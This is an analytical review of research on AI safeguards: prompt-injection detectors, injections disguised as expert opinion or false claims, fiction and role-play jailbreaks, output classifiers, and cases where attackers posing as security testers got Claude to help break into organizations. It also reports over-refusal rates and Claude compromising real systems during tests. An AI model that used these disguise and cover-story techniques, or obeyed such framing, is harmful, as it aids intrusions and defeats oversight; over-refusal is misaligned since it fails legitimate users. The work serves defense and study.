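Many companies try to stop such attacks with a filter that labels incoming text as harmless or malicious before the agent reads it. OpenAI argues that these filters usually miss attacks as well developed as this one. Judging the email correctly requires knowing whether the meeting took place, whether the compliance system belongs to the company and whether the sender has the authority to ask for employee records. None of that information is in the text, so the filter's task is the same as detecting a lie, often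 without the facts that would expose it.

The argument is strongest when an honest person could have sent the same message. This email did not quite meet that standard because it included a claim that the recipient's AI assistant had full authorization to process employee profiles, which few colleagues would think to write. A filter could treat that claim as a warning sign. An attacker could leave it out, but the attack might then work less often.

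The README results also suggest that filters can catch some attacks without determining whether anyone is lying, because a request to send away a private file is out of place in a setup guide. A request to share an employee's address with a compliance system is more ordinary, at least in a human resources department. A filter has less evidence of an attack when the agent's user might want the harmful action.

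OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. But OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and even a well-trained worker will sometimes believe them, so the employer also limits how much each worker can refund.

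## Injected text written as expert opinion, and what detectors learn

OpenAI argued that filters usually miss injections written to look like ordinary work. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) measured how much writing style affects detection by giving detectors the same malicious goal in two styles.

### One goal in two styles

The experiment used 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general questions. In each task, an AI model received a document of 200 to 400 words and a job, such as recommending whether to buy or sell a stock. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. In the open version, the injected text ordered the model to give that answer, for example by telling it to disregard its instructions. For the disguised version, another language model read the document and wrote a passage in the same professional style that presented the attacker's answer as an expert's conclusion.

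The detector was also a language model. Its prompt contained three open attacks and two clean documents as examples, and it had to label each new document and state its confidence.

| Model used as the detector | Open commands detected | Disguised passages detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% |

Both models were highly confident in nearly all of their misses, including 58 of Gemini's 60. Llama was just as confident when it was right, so having a person review only the uncertain cases would have caught very few of its misses. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found that three publicly released detectors were also nearly certain about the attacks they missed.

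Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is far behind the models of late 2026. The disguises may also be better than some attackers could manage, because the model that wrote them had read the exact document. Under Pai's description, the attacker could not have read it, although someone who edits a shared report would have.

Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. It lists 122 missed and 14 caught attacks in Llama's 135 disguised trials, which is one too many. It describes 118 of the 122 misses as high-confidence and 12 as low-confidence, which is eight too many. It also gives Llama's detection rate for disguised passages as 9.7%, 10.4% and 11.1%. These errors are far too small to explain the fall in detection from 93.8%.

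### Text that belongs to no harmful category

Pai also tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that checks text against 13 categories of harm, such as violence and hate speech. It flagged 11.1% of the open commands and none of the disguised passages.

Advice to sell a stock belongs to none of those categories. It is harmful here only because a stranger inserted it into a report that someone will rely on, and the classifier does not check for that. The disguise made little difference, since Llama Guard 3 also missed 88.9% of the undisguised commands. Pai (2026), in *PARSE*, therefore calls the result a category mismatch rather than a defeated detector. The zero is also less certain than it looks, because Pai had not saved the original disguised passages and had to test the classifier on substitutes.

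*PARSE* describes a test with 122 excerpts from real documents, including company filings, federal regulations and medical abstracts. When the system blocked every document that the newer Llama Guard 4 flagged, the attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.9%. But the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 91.8% to 64.8%, which Pai attributes to the classifier rejecting ordinary professional text.

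### Whether the disguise helps the attack succeed

An attack that gets past a detector still fails unless the agent accepts the injected text. In the first experiment, in May 2026, the disguise made attacks less successful on Llama and more successful on Gemini. In June, *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) reported a different pattern on the same 45 tasks.

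| Model attacked, with no detector | Open, May | Disguised, May | Open, June | Disguised, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 11.8% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.4% | 65.9% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 14.4% |

The June test used one standard open command instead of 20 different ones, which may explain some of the change in the open results, but it does not explain why disguised attacks on Gemini succeeded only a third as often as before. So these results do not settle whether the disguise makes an agent more likely to obey. The clearest case is Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the three models, which ignored the open command in all 90 trials but accepted 13 of 90 disguised passages.

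Once a detector is in place, the disguise helps the attacker even on Llama. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $s$ the attack success rate. If the two are independent, the share of attacks that escape detection and also succeed is

$$(1 - d)\,s$$

With the May figures for Llama, this is 1.2% for open commands and 10.7% for disguised passages. For Gemini, it is zero for open commands and 29% for disguised passages.

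### Showing the detector some disguised attacks

Pai tried to improve detection by adding three disguised passages to the detector's prompt as examples, one from each field. Gemini's detection rate for disguised attacks rose from 54.8% to 90.4%, but Llama's rose only from 11.1% to 19.4%. Pai suggests that only the stronger model could generalize from three examples.

The experiment did not measure false positives. Gemini may have learned to recognize planted opinions, or to treat expert opinions in general as suspect. The second would make it much less useful to an analyst.

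The later work on real documents gives some reason for optimism. Pai had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify a document's field and then score each sentence from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that it was injected. Injected sentences averaged 0.406 and legitimate ones 0.019. None of the 104 legitimate sentences with words such as "shall" or "must" reached 0.6, the threshold for high risk, but only 42.2% of the injected sentences did. The scores may partly reflect who wrote the text, since a language model wrote all the injected passages and people presumably wrote most of the documents.

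Another remedy is to have a model rewrite each document in neutral language, which removes the style before the agent sees it. In the June tests, which used invented documents, Pai found that this cut the success of disguised attacks by 55% to 84%, depending on the model. On the real excerpts it made almost no difference (24.6%, compared with 25.4% without it). The rewriting also removed useful information, including every figure in one sentence about a company's sales.

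### Position, vocabulary and topic

Pai's detector had only a handful of examples to learn from, but defenses trained on large collections of attacks can also learn the wrong lesson. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed this using only harmless text. They tested separate detectors, as well as language models given extra training to resist injected instructions, and described three biases.

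In the training data, an attack often comes after the legitimate task, so a model can learn to treat a later position as a sign of an attack. Li and colleagues gave models two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. A Llama model trained with a method called StruQ failed to answer the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. This was partly the intended behavior, because the second question was in a part of the prompt reserved for outside data, where the model is supposed to ignore instructions. But a Mistral model trained with a similar method, SecAlign, failed to answer 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second, even though both were in the user's own instructions.

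Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of harmless prompts that contained three words common in attacks. The words explain only part of this difference, since Lakera Guard still flagged 47.7% of the latter prompts after the researchers removed those words. Removing the words had a larger effect on a detector from the company ProtectAI, whose false positive rate dropped from 53.9% to 23.8%.

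The training data mostly covers two topics, instructions and security. On science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, StruQ training reduced Llama's average accuracy from 31.6% to 12.8%. This is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' interpretation that defenses work poorly on unfamiliar topics. For three of the four retrained models, the published averages match those from the two-question test to within a tenth of a percentage point, so much of the loss may be the position bias measured again. When a general knowledge question came first, the StruQ model answered 60% correctly, not far below the original model's 68%.

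### Both kinds of error in one detector

A detector that relies on such cues can miss attacks that lack them and reject harmless text that contains them. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found both errors in the same products. He tested 15 detectors on text that an agent's tools would return, such as calendar entries and bank records, taken from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench.

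ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of the harmless results from AgentDojo. Since one false alarm can stop a whole task, it would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. Liu then raised the detector's threshold until it flagged 1% of harmless results. At that threshold it caught 0.5% of the injections, while flagging results at random would have caught 1%. Another detector, PIGuard, scored a two-word message confirming a password change as certain to be an attack.

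These injections were open commands, so disguise cannot explain the misses. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that have the same form as their training data. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code that closely resembled its training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Training on an attack did not help when the format was new. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used with τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others.

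### Training on more varied attacks

The performance of the best detector Liu tested, from Horizon-Labs, suggests that better training data can help. Its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results, and Liu found no overlap between this training data and the attacks in his tests. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo, all of those in τ-bench, and 37.7% of those in the benchmark of emails, tables and code. None of the attacks were written to evade it.

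Other detectors from 2026 also did well on unfamiliar attacks, according to their creators. *WARD* (2026) trains a detector against an attacker that keeps searching for prompts the detector misses, and reports nearly perfect detection rates on four benchmarks for web-browsing agents that differ substantially from the detector's training data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports an 88.0% detection rate on new variants at a 4.7% false positive rate, but all the variants belonged to one family of attacks.

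*AlignSentinel* (2026) takes a more promising approach to disguised attacks by checking whether an instruction fits the user's task instead of whether it sounds like an attack. Its error rates were close to zero in some tests. Pai's passages would still be hard to detect this way, because an opinion about selling a stock fits a request for investment advice. Training the agent itself may help. In an example from *SecPO* (2026), the injected text was a request for a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis. A model trained with the paper's method gave the correct diagnosis, while one trained with an older method accepted the false one.

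Reducing false positives has proved harder. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, retrained a detector with 419 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, such as explanations of security problems. Its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless prompts about related topics from public collections, which include real conversations with chatbots. They did not try training on prompts from those collections, which might work better. The original detector made few mistakes on ordinary text, but they calculate that even there, only 7% of its alarms would be real if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack.

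A detector can learn to recognize where its training examples came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 collections of prompts, many of which were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A classifier can do well on such data by learning that anything formatted like a certain collection of business emails is harmless. Fomin scored the classifiers by how often they rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.996 on new prompts from the training collections and 0.912 on collections left out of training. Several standard remedies, such as weighting some training examples more heavily, did not close the gap.

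Detectors that recognize only familiar attacks still have some value, because many real attacks are unoriginal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, most of them based on a few templates. The count includes only injections that the survey's methods could detect, so it may leave out well-disguised ones.

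### When the injection is a false claim

Pai's disguised passages work more like false evidence than commands. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of injection that covers both. They count text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it contains an instruction.

Suppose a customer service agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has said that the order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer writes in the submitted evidence that the authorized refund is $1,074.99. The buyer's statement is an injection because the buyer has no authority to set the amount. If the user had asked only what the buyer was claiming, the same statement would be the information the agent needed.

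Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases of this kind and wrote several versions of each attack, all with the same harmful result. They tested a defense that detects suspected injections and removes them before the agent reads the text. Attacks that directly stated the outcome the attacker wanted succeeded 2.4% of the time. The rate was 9.5% for attacks that gave a false explanation of a figure, such as saying the displayed refund left out a repair allowance, and 12.1% for attacks that made a false statement about the current facts. As with the work email that OpenAI described, the message itself does not contain the facts that would show the buyer's claim is false.

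## Harmful requests presented as fiction

Someone who wants a dangerous procedure from an AI model may ask for a scene in which a character explains it, because the instructions can work even when everyone knows the story is fiction. A false claim about a refund, by contrast, does harm only if the agent believes it. In the fiction case, the user is the possible attacker, and the safeguard is either the model's own refusal or a separate detector that reads the conversation.

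An exemption for fiction lets novelists write about crime, which is reasonable because reading about a poisoning doesn't normally help anyone commit one. But if the exemption covers everything that looks like fiction, it also covers stories that contain usable instructions.

### A plot and a procedure

Suppose a writer asks for a chapter in which a pharmacist poisons a business partner. The plot needs a motive, an opportunity and a clue for the detective to find, such as a page missing from the pharmacy's records. The chapter can be tense and believable without naming the poison or teaching the reader how to kill anyone.

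A second user asks for a chapter about the same pharmacist, but wants the character to teach an apprentice the whole method, accurately enough for it to work. The characters and dialogue are now surface features, and the method is the payload. Without the characters and dialogue, the first chapter would have almost nothing left, while the second would still contain a set of instructions.

Many requests fall between harmless fiction and clear attempts to get harmful instructions through a story. Writers of technical thrillers want details that experts will find convincing, and some of those details are in any public library. Knowing that a text is fiction doesn't show how complete its instructions are, how easily the reader could find them elsewhere or how much damage they could do, so a safeguard has to check these separately.

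### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has separate rules for depictions and instructions. The rule against erotica and extreme gore makes an exception for "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The rule against helping with illegal activity has no exception for art and requires the model to refuse "guidance, instructions, actionable steps, or improvements to user-provided plans".

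The second rule also has more authority. OpenAI can relax the rule on gore for a particular product, but nobody, including OpenAI, can override the rule on illegal activity in a conversation.

A user's stated purpose can still change whether the model should answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, and the model should calculate it. If the user says they are building the bomb and need to buy explosives, the model should refuse the same calculation, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about a user's intent just to decide whether to refuse. Asking would achieve little, since anyone can claim to be writing a novel.

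The model may also translate, summarize or correct the grammar of sensitive text that a user supplies, because the user already has the content and the change adds little risk. But it should not fill in missing parts or correct harmful instructions. For example, it could fix the spelling in a violent chapter of a writer's draft, but should not correct errors in a harmful procedure that a character describes.

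These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on August 18, 2026, that covered topics such as teenage users and false premises, but they list no changes concerning creative writing.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgment. It treats refusing to engage with fiction as a form of excessive caution and asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone will use the information to do harm. A few limits, such as the ban on serious help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, are absolute and apply to fiction too.

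Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. If a thousand people asked for the first pharmacist chapter, nearly all would want something to read, and the chapter would not help the few who wanted to poison someone. If a thousand people asked for the working method, a handful of poisoners among them would be a good reason to leave it out, though the model could still write the scene for everyone.

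Both documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### How much the framing changes

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti et al., 2025) found that 25 models gave unsafe answers to about 8% of harmful requests in prose and about 43% of the same requests in verse.

Role-play can have an even larger effect on small models. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters on 920 harmful requests from two standard collections. They presented each request first alone and then inside four scenarios that gave the model a role, without disguising the request itself. Depending on the model and the collection, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests.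 With role-play, they refused between 0% and 10.4% on average across the four scenarios.

The scenarios were professional or academic, such as an analysis of a historical case, so the results may not carry over to short stories. For three of the models, the plain requests also differed from the role-play requests by including a standard message that told the model to be a helpful assistant. The fourth model, Gemma, cannot take such a message, so neither of its conditions included one, and its refusals also fell sharply with role-play.

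Another experiment kept that message the same and added the parts of the role-play one at a time. Adding a scenario to a prompt that already had instructions about the answer raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points on average. Adding a persona to a prompt that already had the instructions and a scenario raised it by a further 12.4 points. The effect of each part depended on which others were present, so a safeguard that checked only for personas would miss much of the problem.

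### Whether the model misses the harm

A model might answer a harmful request in a role-play because the scenario keeps it from detecting the harm, or because it detects the harm but does not refuse. To find out which, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then compared the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads, at the request and at the markers just before the answer begins.

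At each place, they averaged the states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. Let $r$ be this difference without role-play and $\delta$ the difference with it. Leaving out a tiny term that prevents division by zero, their score is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means that the original difference remains at full strength, and a score of 0 means that it has vanished. On one of the collections, for requests that the models refused without role-play but not with it, the score was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but only between 0.09 and 0.14 just before the answer. When a model refused despite the role-play, the score before the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

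This favors the second explanation. The models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but most of that difference was gone by the time the models began to answer.

The high score at the request is less surprising than it looks, because a harmful request and its harmless partner contain different words. Role-play does not change those words, so the model's states there are bound to differ somewhat. The markers before the answer are identical for every request, so any difference there must come from the earlier text. The scores are also averages over many requests and do not show that a model identified any particular request as harmful.

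Better evidence comes from changing the internal states directly. When the researchers added the missing difference back just before the answer, refusals rose to as much as 100%. When they removed it from plain requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. These first tests used the same requests the researchers had used to calculate the difference, which probably inflated the results. In later tests on requests they had set aside, undoing the scenario's average effect reduced harmful answers in all four models by 13 to 72 percentage points.

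However, the repair also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, which made it unsuitable as a safeguard. The researchers had found a place where they could control refusal, but they had not found a way to restore it only for harmful requests.

### Long stories and alarming words

A separate detector is not playing the role, so it might catch a request that the model goes on to answer. But detectors also have trouble with fiction. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that screens both requests and answers. It can sort them into 14 categories, such as violence and privacy violations, and label 11 methods of attack, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios.

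GLiGuard had an average F1 score of 87.7 out of 100 on five collections of requests, while the best of the six larger detectors in the comparison scored 89.4. F1 combines precision and recall.

The researchers then examined some of the errors by hand and found that GLiGuard had missed harmful requests inside long, elaborate stories, including one framed as work on a cyberpunk novel. They suggest that a story's length and sophistication dilute the signs of harm. The hypothetical spam filter had a similar weakness, because enough office boilerplate outweighed the request for a card number.

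GLiGuard also flagged harmless text because of single words. It labeled a question about charging for a newsletter as crime, and a remark about bringing a politician to justice as violence. A crime novel contains many such words, so the same detector could plausibly block a harmless chapter and allow a harmful request in a longer chapter.

Zaratiana and colleagues do not report how common either error was. They found that some apparent errors were mistakes in the test data. For example, one request labeled safe asked for help finding a hit man.

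One possible fix is to treat role-play itself as a warning sign. The researchers tried a broader version, in which GLiGuard flagged any request that appeared to use one of the attack methods.

| Collection of requests | F1 without the rule | F1 with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 98.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 70.3 |
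| **Average** | **87.0** | **87.2** |

The rule helped on the two collections of clearly harmful or adversarial requests and hurt on the others, so the average barely changed. The researchers used the harm categories as the second check instead. The test covered all 11 attack methods together, so it does not show the effect of flagging role-play alone.

### Refusals of harmless requests

When models refuse too readily, they fail the people the exemption for fiction is meant to serve. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta et al., 2026) describes models that refuse sensitive requests, or reply with generic warnings, when they could safely meet the user's need. One model declined to describe how people of a particular race typically dress because doing so might promote stereotypes.

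To fix this, the researchers have the model rewrite the request to keep the user's likely need and drop the harmful detail. The model then uses the rewritten request to improve its first answer, and the researchers train it on the improved answers. For the dress question, this method produced a cultural overview with suitable caveats. In the same way, a novelist who asked for too much technical detail could get a scene that leaves out the procedure.

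The effect of training varied widely between models. After training, a small Llama model gave a more helpful answer than the original in 89.7% of comparisons and a less helpful one in 9.1%, while both Mistral models became less helpful. Another language model judged helpfulness, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers in about three quarters of a sample.

Manoranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of rewriting without any training. It helped most with the most harmful requests, where the rewritten answer won 63.4% of comparisons and lost 21.4%. With harmless requests, wins and losses were equal at about 32%, since the original answers were usually adequate. The method is therefore better at replacing a justified refusal with something useful than at improving ordinary answers.

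A more recent measurement shows how strongly refusals depend on training data. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3.5-9B on different collections of safety examples. They tested each copy on several sets of harmful requests and on five sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training collection | Number of examples | Includes harmless lookalikes | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
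|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | No | 3% | 40% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | No | 4% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | Yes | 10% | 28% |
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | Yes | 10% | 16% |

The researchers created the last collection themselves. The copies trained on harmful examples alone were the safest, but they refused well over a third of the harmless requests. The copies also trained on harmless lookalikes refused fewer of those requests but gave unsafe answers more often. The difference between the last two rows suggests that the choice of examples matters more than their number.

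The averages combine tests with very different results. The copy trained on the researchers' own collection refused 4% of the harmless requests in one set and 34% in another. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because the test requests are meant to look dangerous. The tests cover harmless requests in general, so they do not measure how often a model refuses to help with a story.

### Judging the answer

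The main alternative is to judge what the model writes. A detector that reads the pharmacist chapter can check whether it contains a working method, instead of predicting this from the request. The check doesn't depend on whether the user is really a novelist, and it can allow a dark story that nobody could use to hurt anyone.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, make a similar argument. They found that several defenses that rely on analyzing the request worked poorly against attacks that bury the harmful aim in an elaborate scenario. Their own system works in three stages:

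1. The model summarizes what the user wants, leaving out irrelevant background, and stops if the aim is harmful.
2. If it continues, the model examines its own answer and rates its confidence that the answer is safe.
3. If the rating is uncertain, the model rewrites the answer to remove the risk while still meeting the user's need.

The first stage would help with a long story, since a one-line summary has little room for characters and scenery. It also saves time, because the system can reject an obvious attack without writing an answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that examining answers adds delay. The design relies on the model to judge its own work, so a scenario that misleads the model while it writes might mislead it again when it checks.

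Judging answers is not easy either. Zaratiana and colleagues tested GLiGuard and six larger detectors on both tasks.

| Detector | Average F1 on requests | Average F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| GLiGuard | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| NemoGuard | 84.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 69.6 | 66.5 |

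Every detector scored lower on answers than on requests. The two tasks mostly used different collections, so the gap may come partly from harder test material. But the scores are no reason to expect a detector to be more accurate just because it reads the answer. The advantage of checking the answer is that it contains the payload, if there is one.

An answer can also be hard to judge without the request. A list of quantities might be for a cake or a poison, and a short reply may mean nothing without the question. Some newer systems therefore evaluate the request and answer together.

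### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested this approach at length. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The researchers started with a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they call a constitution, though it is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. They had language models use the list to generate large numbers of harmful and harmless examples in many styles, then trained the classifiers on these examples. The classifier for answers checks the text as the model produces it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

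This is still a category-based safeguard, because the list defines what the classifiers should block. But the categories concern what the text contains, so a story can pass if it only mentions a dangerous subject and should not pass if it contains restricted instructions.

Anthropic first tested a prototype through red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard on its developer's behalf. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer a whole set of forbidden questions in detail. None found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built an improved version.

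In a test of the improved version on 10,000 computer-generated attacks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. In a public challenge in February 2025, participants spent about 3,700 more hours attacking the system. Four of them got past all eight levels, and one of these found a universal jailbreak. The result from the prototype's 3,000 hours of testing therefore did not hold for the version that was practical to use.

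*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which corrects a weakness of the earlier version by judging each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The new system first screens every exchange with a check that uses very little compute, then sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier that uses more.

The low-compute check is a simple calculation on the model's internal states rather than on the text. It might help against role-play because Chowdhury and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests still differed inside their models even when refusals disappeared. However, they studied other models and did not test this kind of detector.

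The second stage prevents most false alarms in the first from becoming refusals. Suppose the first stage flags 50,000 of a million harmless exchanges, and the second stage blocks 1% of those. The system then refuses only 500 harmless exchanges, or 0.05% of the total, although the first stage has a false positive rate of 5%. The second classifier, which takes more compute, also has to process only one harmless exchange in 20. The drawback is that the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage doesn't flag.

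| | Improved first version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifiers judge | The request and the answer separately | The answer in the context of the conversation |
| Red-teaming | About 3,700 hours in the public challenge | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |
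| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The successor's red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. The two rounds of red-teaming differed in length, participants and rules, so the table does not show exactly how much harder the successor is to defeat. Its lower compute use and rarer refusals are clearer improvements, and they weaken the objection that checking answers is too slow and too strict for everyday use.

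Determined attackers can still sometimes hide or break up harmful content so that a classifier does not recognize it. There are also mathematical limits to what any output filter can guarantee.

The refusal rate is also low because the classifiers cover few topics. Anthropic built them mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary conversations involve. A classifier that covered every crime in a detective novel would have many more borderline cases. For a story like the pharmacist's, the main safeguard is still the model's own judgment about how much detail to include.

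## Attackers who claimed to be security testers

In a penetration test, a company hires security testers to attack its own systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. Testers often need a working attack method from a model, whereas a novelist can get a good chapter of a crime story without one. In 2025, a group of spies posed as testers to get Claude's help in breaking into real organizations.

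### The November 2025 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

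The attackers told the coding agent Claude Code that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They also built software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, which hid the jobs' combined purpose, and the false role explained why someone would want the work done. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs for penetration testing, which also fitted the story.

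Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the operation sent several requests per second, faster than anyone could type them.

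The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Doubts about the 90%

Outside experts mostly accepted that the campaign took place but questioned how autonomous it was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, calls the campaign a hybrid operation and thinks existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds many details plausible but probably overstated, and notes that state-backed groups have automated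 parts of their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, considers the attacks themselves trivial and is more worried that an AI model coordinated them.

The percentage also depends on what is measured. In Anthropic's example, people contributed about 3% to 4% of the working time, if the short ends of the two ranges are paired with each other and the long ends likewise, but those few minutes included the decision to attack. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so any work the group did elsewhere would be missing or guessed at. Its report includes no network addresses or code samples that outsiders could use to check the account.

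Some of the report's evidence supports the skeptics. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. But a lower figure would not change how the attackers got Claude to help, which is the part of the case that matters most for safeguards.

### The same request from two people

A security tester hired by a company and a criminal planning to rob it might both ask a model to find a flaw in the company's server and prove that an intruder could use it. Their requests can be identical, and so can the answers they need. Checking the output helps with fiction but not here, because a correct answer contains a working attack in both cases.

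Security testers differ from attackers in having authorization, meaning permission from someone with the right to give it. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse covers activities useful to both attackers and defenders when a user lacks permission or exceeds it. A user can describe a contract or paste one into the conversation, but the model usually cannot verify it.

Anthropic's exercise of imagining everyone who might send the same message gives a less satisfying result here than it did for the pharmacist story. If 950 of 1,000 senders are honest testers and 50 are attackers, a model that sees only the message can help all of them or none. A compromise that leaves out the working attack would fail all 950 testers. If the model instead helps only people who pass an identity check, and 80% of the testers and 2% of the attackers pass, it helps 760 testers and one attacker but turns away 190 testers.

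A statement about permission can also be wrong when nobody is lying. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes security evaluations in which Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests, the environments were connected to the internet, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents and no others as serious. The company said its usual safeguards, which it had turned off for the tests, would have blocked the behavior.

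### A bug hunter who wanted the logs deleted

Another attacker used a similar cover story soon after Anthropic published its report. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes findings by Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, about attacks on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. The attacker claimed to be seeking a bug bounty, a reward for finding and reporting flaws in an organization's systems.

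When the instructions included deleting logs and command history, Claude objected that someone on a genuine bug bounty doesn't need to hide their actions and in fact has to document them. The attacker then changed approach, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused some requests. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands the attacker sent to the agencies' computers.

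Claude's objection shows that a message sometimes contains evidence about authorization. An instruction to hide the traces of a test makes little sense if the owner has asked for a report. But an attacker can leave that instruction out or present it differently, and the rest of the work looks the same as a real test.

The extent of the damage is disputed. Gambit reported that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, but Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to seek attention. The misuse of Claude is better established, because Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the attacker had eventually bypassed Claude's safeguards.

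### Watching the whole account

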